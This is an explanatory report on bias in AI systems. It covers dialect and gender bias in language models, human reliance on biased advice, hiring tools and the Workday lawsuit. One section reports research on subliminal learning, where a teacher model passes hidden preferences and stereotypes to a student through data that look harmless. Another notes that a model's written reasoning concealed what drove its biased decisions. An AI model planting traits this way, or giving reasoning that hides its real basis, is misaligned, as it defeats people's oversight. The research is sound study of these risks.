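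In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than those with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the form of discrimination that is easiest to test. An employer who checked a model only by swapping names could conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants and miss the penalty for dialect.

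The size of the bias also depends on how the model is asked. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most gaps were small to moderate. One of the largest was in how articulate the tweets were rated, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. When the models saw both tweets in a pair together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. This matters for any task that ranks people against each other, although some other versions of Llama, one of the models tested, did not show the same increase.

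Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not remove the bias, and often made it worse in side-by-side comparisons. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found much the same with seven German dialects, where naming the dialect increased the bias more than using it did. Perhaps training on ratings has reduced the bias models show when race is mentioned, but not when a dialect is named. Even for race the reduction is uneven, since every model in *Aligning to What?* (2025) linked unfavourable traits to African Americans when race was explicit.

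Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap directly by retraining one model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but widened it for others. Results were mixed when the model compared tweets side by side.

### Care records with only the sex changed

A biased summary is harder to notice than a biased score, because every sentence in it may be true. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) examines language models' summaries of real notes that social workers for a London council wrote about 617 older people. Such summaries are useful because a care record can cover decades and staff may not have time to read it all.

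Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each note with the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". A program then checked that the sentences in both versions had the same number of words. Four models summarised every version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and the other two were older models included for comparison.

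Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between the sexes in the words and themes that Rickman counted. Gemma's did.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to describe the document when it was about a woman ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") but the person when it was about a man ("Mr Smith has care needs").

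The differences in health terms were small on average, at 5 per cent for physical health and 8 per cent for mental health, but they could be large for one person. From the same notes, Gemma produced a summary for a man that listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and one for a woman that mentioned "health complications". A 78-year-old man was described as having "a complex medical history", and his female counterpart as "living alone in a town house". Gemma had mostly left things out of the women's summaries and had seldom invented the men's illnesses. In a search for 54 medical terms, Rickman found only 18 cases, across all four models, of a diagnosis that was not in the notes.

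Rating how positive a text is, a common automated check, would have missed this bias. Rickman ran two programs that do this, and both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. Those summaries included less about what was wrong with the women, but on this measure alone Gemma seemed to favour them. Rickman had to discard a third program because it rated the original notes differently when only the sex changed.

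A biased summary would cause harm by affecting the decisions of the person who reads it. English councils allocate care according to need, and a care manager who can't visit everyone at once must decide whom to visit first. Suppose one summary mentions a serious fall and a broken bone in the neck, while another, about a woman, mentions only "current situation and her healthcare needs". The manager would probably visit the first person sooner, even if both summaries came from identical notes. A visit should reveal the missing injury, but the woman would already have waited longer. If the manager decided from the summary that she didn't need a visit, the omission might go unnoticed.

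Rickman did not test whether the summaries affect care. No care manager read them, and the study did not measure who received care or how much. It used notes of 200 to 500 words, not full records, and excluded cases such as domestic violence, where changing the person's sex would change the situation. It also does not cover bias by ethnicity or any newer model a council might use. Llama 3's good result may not apply to other documents, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. An effect on care is plausible but unknown, unlike the hospital risk score's measurable effect on who qualified for extra help.

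### A preference passed on through numbers

Bias in a model's text can also spread to other models. According to Scientific American, developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers because it is efficient, a method called distillation. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a model for a particular culture that got more than half its later training data from other models. A model trained on Gemma's summaries could learn to leave out women's illnesses, though a developer could at least find the fault by comparing the summaries with the notes.

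In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the training data would not reveal the bias. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with the original code. They gave a "teacher" model a standing instruction that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed any answer that was not a properly formatted list. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the lists and asked it to name its favourite animal.

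Students often named the teacher's animal much more than before. Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so the researchers trained a control student on lists from a model with no such instruction. The clearest result came when they replaced animals with politicians. A control student based on the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student whose teacher had been told to love Trump named him in about 78 per cent.

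The teacher's lists were almost indistinguishable from the control lists. For one animal, the panda, a simple statistical model scored 0.53 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0, illustrates the idea. Suppose its number output equals a + b and its preference for owls equals b. Raising b to 0.1 creates a teacher whose number output is also 0.1. A student that starts with both parameters at 0 is then trained to match that output. Both parameters affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training included no questions about owls.

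A student with a different base model might produce its number answers from a − b instead. To reach 0.1, training would raise a to 0.05 and lower b to −0.05, which would reduce the student's preference for owls.

The general argument is similar. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J describe how much each parameter affects each number answer. The teacher's answers then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If a student starts at the base and takes one small training step to reduce its squared error, its parameters change by:

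s = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

s · d = η |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) shows that the squared distance between the two models changes by |s|² − 2(s · d). If there is any overlap, a small enough step therefore brings the student's parameters closer to the teacher's overall, though not necessarily each one. In the toy model, b moves towards the teacher's value while a moves away from it. The same parameters also affect answers unrelated to numbers, so some of those answers can become more like the teacher's too.

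The theorem covers only one small step from a shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees later steps will go in the same direction. The theorem also doesn't predict how much of a preference will transfer, or whether it will be strong enough to notice.

A shared base model helps a lot but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models. They measured how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how much the animal's probability rose in those cases.

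| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

### How easily it fails

Subliminal learning is real but unreliable. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, Ministral. In Qwen, students trained on lists from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) got a meaningful effect from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

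The training method may matter too. Many of these experiments used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as its training, but in only 13 per cent when the instruction was missing, compared with 9 per cent before any training. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference while training all the parameters, but in a very small model, so the question is still open for the larger models people use.

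### Has anyone shown it for prejudice?

A stereotype is more complex than a favourite animal because it links a group to a trait. *Subliminal Steering* found that the usual method failed to pass on beliefs about a relation between several things, such as "AI is superior to humans". This gives some reason to doubt that prejudice would pass through lists of numbers.

Hatami and colleagues came closer to testing bias against people, using models that handle pictures. They trained teacher models to prefer faces with a certain feature, such as a beard or a hat, and then had them write numbers in response to pictures of geometric shapes. Student models trained on those numbers could pick up the preference, as measured against students of a control teacher. A preference about beards or headwear could act as a proxy for sex or religion, but the study did not test bias against any group.

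*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports that training on stories and computer code from a deliberately biased model made other models answer with more stereotypes about race, sex, religion and poverty, even after filters had removed references to the groups. This is evidence that prejudice can pass through data that look harmless, but it is weaker than the evidence from the animal experiments. The main comparison was with models that had received no extra training, so some of the change may have come from the training itself. The results also use the highest bias score each model reached during training. Finally, a story can carry meaning that a filter misses, which a list of numbers can't do in the same way.

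In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its preference or prejudice. They did not test whether an unintended bias, such as the penalty for dialect, would pass to a student through unrelated data. To find out, a developer has to test the student itself, for example with the paired tweets, because clean training data can't rule out the bias.

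## What people do with biased advice

Organisations that use scoring software often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. British police chiefs defended their face searches by pointing out that officers check every match, although inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on the results. If reviewers recognised biased advice and ignored it, a biased model would do little harm. Researchers have tested this by giving people deliberately biased advice.

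### Doctors and a biased diagnosis

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read each patient's history and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without help and then six with a model's ratings, three of which came from a biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

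| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. The heatmaps' benefit of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that the patients did not have.

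A hospital that checked only average accuracy could miss this harm. Suppose a model works normally for 90 per cent of patients and is biased for the other 10 per cent, with effects as large as those in the study. Clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), so the model would look like an improvement even though clinicians made many more mistakes with one group. The average would fall only if the bias affected more than about a fifth of patients.

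### An instruction or a flag

The wording of advice can matter more than an explanation of it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

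Some participants got no advice. Others got it from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table gives the odds of calling the police for African-American men and for Muslim men, each divided by the odds for other men.

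| | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment, and only the ratios for biased instructions differ clearly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30 per cent of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40 per cent of African-American men in the same situation. Medical experience did little to protect participants from the influence of biased advice. Participants seemed unbiased without advice, but the summaries stated race openly, which may have made participants more careful.

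The flags did less harm largely because people ignored them. Non-experts did not clearly follow flags even from an unbiased model, so the milder wording would also have made good advice useless to them. Clinicians did better, following the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's, perhaps because the biased model suggested calling the police implausibly often.

### Equal candidates, unequal advice

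In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested biased advice in hiring. They asked 528 Americans, recruited online, to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, while the fifth man was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Participants had four minutes for each job, first without advice and then with recommendations they believed came from AI.

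The table shows how often participants picked more white candidates than non-white ones. The moderate advice favoured either white or non-white candidates about three-quarters of the time. Three real language models had favoured white candidates about that often with the same kind of CVs.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
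| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The widely reported figure of 90 per cent applies to the most extreme advice and to high-status jobs. With moderate bias, participants reproduced the model's preference almost exactly. Even those who rated the advice as poor changed their choices a great deal when it always favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

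This doesn't show that people would follow a model that recommended a clearly worse candidate. The four suitable men were equally good, so using the advice to break the tie was reasonable in any single decision. The bias appeared only over many decisions. But near-ties are common in hiring, and a reviewer who sees each shortlist separately can't notice that the ties always go the same way.

### Tests with newer models

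Recent medical trials have used much better models, though they tested ordinary errors rather than bias against a group. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

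In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may have misled them, but the researchers did not randomly vary the citations, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for the model's. Writing down an answer first is a common suggestion for keeping reviewers independent, but these physicians did so and still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases.

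Training in AI isn't enough to protect doctors from bad advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians completed a 20-hour AI course, then diagnosed imaginary patients with optional help from GPT-4o. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice.

### Why reviewers let the bias through

People can defer to software even when it is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

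Following advice can be sensible, and this makes the problem harder to solve. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a reviewer as someone who starts with a belief and updates it using the model's prediction. In a simple version, the reviewer takes a weighted average:

final estimate = w × model's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

If the errors follow bell curves and are independent, the best weight depends on how large the reviewer thinks each side's typical error is:

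w = own error² / (own error² + model's error²)

A reviewer who believes the model's typical error is half their own should give it a weight of 0.8. If the model underrates women by 10 points and the reviewer is unbiased, the final estimate for a woman is still 8 points too low. If the reviewer had enough time and information to halve their own error, they would give the model a weight of 0.5, and the bias would fall to 5 points. The reviewer can remove the bias completely only by ignoring the model or by knowing about the bias and correcting for it.

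This may explain why people depend more on advice when they lack time or information, although Wilson and colleagues did not vary their four-minute limit to test this. For example, a care manager who reads only a language model's summary has nothing to check it against.

Reviewers also have their own biases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose which of two real people to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well the people they chose performed. Some got advice from a "generic" model that took sex and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. Others got advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had,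 and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic one. The fair model reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, and German and Italian participants tended to prefer people of their own nationality. Participants had said that nationality mattered more to them than sex, which may explain why they overrode the fair model on nationality. In interviews, they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so some may have followed the generic model because they thought it would pick better performers.

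A reviewer can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines conversations in which a clinician gives an opinion before asking a language model for advice. The model may then repeat the clinician's opinion as if it were an independent second opinion.

### What helped

Warnings about particular answers have worked better than general explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI used advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to diagnose six imaginary patients. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

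The lights were based on the average rating of three other language models, so they might miss a bias that all the models share. All 19 models in Törnberg's test, for example, were less likely to call speakers of African American English hireable. A warning system for bias would need a check without the same fault, such as a record of how the model's past advice turned out for each group.

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging about human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters could look at a model's recommended candidates before searching the CV database, or search it without looking at them. The researchers compared how often equally qualified men and women appeared on the resulting candidate lists. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the model alone,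 but the fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched for more people.

Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. They also worked in very different conditions from Wilson's participants. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per job, could add people the model had missed, and used a database that hid candidates' names, photographs and sex.

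### The case for the algorithm

Even a biased model may be better than the people it advises. British employers favoured English names without any software, and Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men. People are also inconsistent. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* cites figures from Miami, where a Colombian asylum seeker was almost 17 times as likely to be allowed to stay with the most lenient judge as with the strictest. An algorithm gives the same answer each time it is given the same case, and researchers can run it on thousands of cases to look for bias. Once they find a fault, they can correct it everywhere, as the hospital score's maker showed by changing the score's label, and more quickly than anyone could retrain thousands of doctors or judges.

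The strongest evidence for this view comes from a 2018 study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. When judges in New York City decided whether to release defendants before trial, the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers used records of more than 750,000 defendants to build and test a model that predicted this risk without using race.

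According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. People in that group failed to appear 3.6 times as often as defendants overall, and were rearrested 2.4 times as often. In the study's main simulation, using the model's choices instead of the judges' reduced failures to appear, which the researchers call crime, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Alternatively, the model could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The researchers found that it could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

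Such a study is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed them because of something the records don't show, such as their behaviour in court, so released people with similar records may not be a fair comparison.

The researchers solved this by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, who heard similar cases because courts assigned cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 fail to appear. The model then picks 10 people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, all of whose outcomes are known. If 7 of those 10 had failed to appear, 11 failures remain among the 80 still released. The model has then done better than the strict judge, who had 14 failures among 80, and the comparison doesn't require guessing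 how a jailed person would have behaved.

This method can test only decisions to jail more people. The main estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about what those people would have done. Judges may also have had other aims, such as avoiding violent crime. But the prediction target, missing a court date, depends less on where police patrol than an arrest does, so one objection to COMPAS applies less here.

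### When judges have the score

The bail study compared judges' own decisions with those the model would have made alone. In practice, courts usually give judges a score and let them decide, which can produce a different result because the model's predicted gains depend on judges using its advice. Megan Stevenson's 2018 research on Kentucky, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges changed their decisions when they began using a risk tool but gradually returned to their old habits.

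Wording affected real judges too. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky changed the recommendations that went with its risk predictions but not the predictions, and judges' bail decisions changed as a result. Similarly, people in Adam and colleagues' experiment followed an instruction much more readily than a flag.

Judges who override a model may have relevant information that the model lacks, or they may be wrong. Economists have separated these possibilities by comparing each judge with the model at the same release rate, since a judge who jails more people will have fewer failures even if they choose poorly whom to jail. In the court system they studied, about nine in ten judges did worse than the model when they overrode it, while the rest did better in both accuracy and fairness. Human review can therefore improve a model's decisions, but giving every reviewer the same freedom to override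 the model may make those decisions worse on average.

Doctors have had similar trouble using a good model. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites more favourable reviews from 2026, which found clinicians more accurate on average with language models than without them, although the effect varied widely and many of the studies had weaknesses.

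### Which comparison to make

An organisation deciding whether to give its staff a model should compare their decisions with and without it. Testing the model alone won't reveal whether staff ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and even if staff are biased, that doesn't mean the model will make them less so. The organisation should also separate the results by group.

The model's results without human review matter when the organisation is considering letting it decide alone, or wants to know whether overrides help. But a model that predicts a biased label, such as past spending or arrests, more accurately than its reviewers may not make better decisions than they do.

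The most direct test would be to give staff the model's advice in a random selection of cases, withhold it in the rest, and track what happens to the people in both groups. Where staff might remember the advice and apply its pattern to other cases, as participants did in the face experiment, randomising whole offices would be safer than randomising cases.

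## Hiring software: Amazon, language models and the Workday lawsuit

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build software that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, using interviews with five people who were familiar with it and spoke anonymously.

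The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software favoured men for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

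Dastin's account doesn't specify the label, so the cause is uncertain. If the models learned from recruiters' past choices, they may have copied a prejudice, as Franglen's program did. If they scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past employees, a word that few of those employees used could count against a candidate even if the recruiters had been fair.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but they could still discriminate in other ways. The software also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Suppose men are twice as likely as women to use each of ten such words, and each word appears independently of the others. A man is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as a woman to use all ten. Words in real résumés are less independent than this, but a model with 50,000 terms can combine many weak clues, and someone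 checking the list might not suspect any of them.

Amazon also gave up on the software because it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has shown that a particular woman was turned down for a job because of the tool.

### The same résumé under different names

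Language models can read whole résumés, and researchers can test them for bias by changing only the name. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three models rank résumés for a range of jobs by how similar each résumé was to the job description. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent.

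These percentages show how often one group did better, not by how much. With enough résumés, a model that favoured white names very slightly in every test could reach 100 per cent. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the data to make the results more useful to people outside research.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, varied the names, and asked whether to interview each candidate. They also told the models not to discriminate, in four different wordings. When given little other information, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. The table shows the results for GPT-4o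 and versions of Claude and Gemini when the company was Meta.

| Task | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, without company details | Close to zero |
| Yes or no, with company details | 6–9 percentage points |
| Written reasoning first, with company details | None measurable |
| Written reasoning first, with company details, accepting only the top 10 per cent | The gap returned |

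Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. A college could have the same effect as a name, with models favouring candidates linked to the historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed. Neither race nor sex appeared in its reasoning, and an employer who read it would have found only ordinary-sounding reasons.

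### Changing the model from the inside

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that roughly represents race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

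v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, the first of which represents race, and the groups average 3 and 1 on it. The midpoint is 2, so (3, 5) becomes (2, 5). This removes the difference in race but keeps the second number, which might represent experience.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to their race, although the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented examples. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have. The study left out detailed job descriptions, and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women.

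### Why the direction differs

The two studies used different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan's models measured how similar two texts were, so they could easily reflect associations in their training text. Karvonen and Marks mostly tested chat models and told them not to discriminate. Developers train chat models on human ratings. This training may have overcorrected the bias, as Törnberg suggested about newer models.

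Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the models favoured minorities because Meta's description of its culture contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. The bias was about as large when they removed these phrases. They did not compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, so the cause remains uncertain.

Chat models do not all show the same biases. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found statistically significant differences by sex for some combinations of model and job, by race for others, and none for many. With so many combinations, a few would look significant by chance. The paper also warns that a model can look fair because it is bad at judging résumés. A model that picked people at random, as Amazon's nearly did, would treat every group equally but would not identify qualified candidates.

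An employer therefore has to test the tool it uses with its own instructions and job adverts. A test that varies only candidates' names would miss a penalty for dialect like the one Törnberg found. A preference for Black or female candidates doesn't legally offset such a penalty, because American employment law also protects white people and men. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they need no more evidence than other groups to bring a claim.

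### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, whose products help employers collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using its screening tools and been rejected every time. He said he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé showed that he graduated from Morehouse in 1995, which suggests both his race and his age.

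No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies that they do, and says that they assess qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that its customers decide whom to reject.

Early in the case, the parties disputed whether job applicants could sue a software company at all, since the main federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. In January 2024 the court dismissed the complaint because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He then also argued that Workday acted as its customers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported him in a brief described by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

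Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The law's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of that employer. Lin reasoned that if employers hand over a traditional task, such as rejecting candidates, whoever performs it can be liable, whether they use people or software. She wrote that exempting software would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

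Lin had asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor can't be liable either, nobody is. However, Strydom (2026) notes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the theory covers what Workday's own AI does, not screening by criteria that an employer chose. The judge also had to assume at this stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling means only that he has a plausible case.

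### When nobody meant to discriminate

The court rejected Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate, according to a Reuters report that Dayton's BIN 1340 relays in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). It let him continue with a claim of disparate impact, which does not require intent.

To prove intentional discrimination, an applicant must show that an employer treated them worse because of a characteristic such as race. This is difficult when a model has learned to discriminate by itself. Amazon's model, for example, penalised the word "women's", though nobody at the company seems to have wanted it to.

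Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which involved a company that required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one could do well. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. An applicant must identify a practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice that would do less harm. Age cases are easier for employers to defend, because they need only a reasonable factor other than age.

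Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a quick check for disparities by race, sex and ethnic origin, known as the four-fifths rule. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. Suppose a tool passes these applicants to the interview stage:

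| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Passed to interview | 300 | 105 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |

The ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, so the tool fails the check. It would have needed to pass 120 women to reach 0.8. Failing doesn't make the tool illegal, because the employer may be able to justify it. A tool can also be illegal with a ratio above 0.8.

The rule can mislead. If an employer passes 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but the difference could easily be chance. If it passes 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 46 per cent of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, although 4,000 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Courts therefore also consider whether a difference is statistically significant.

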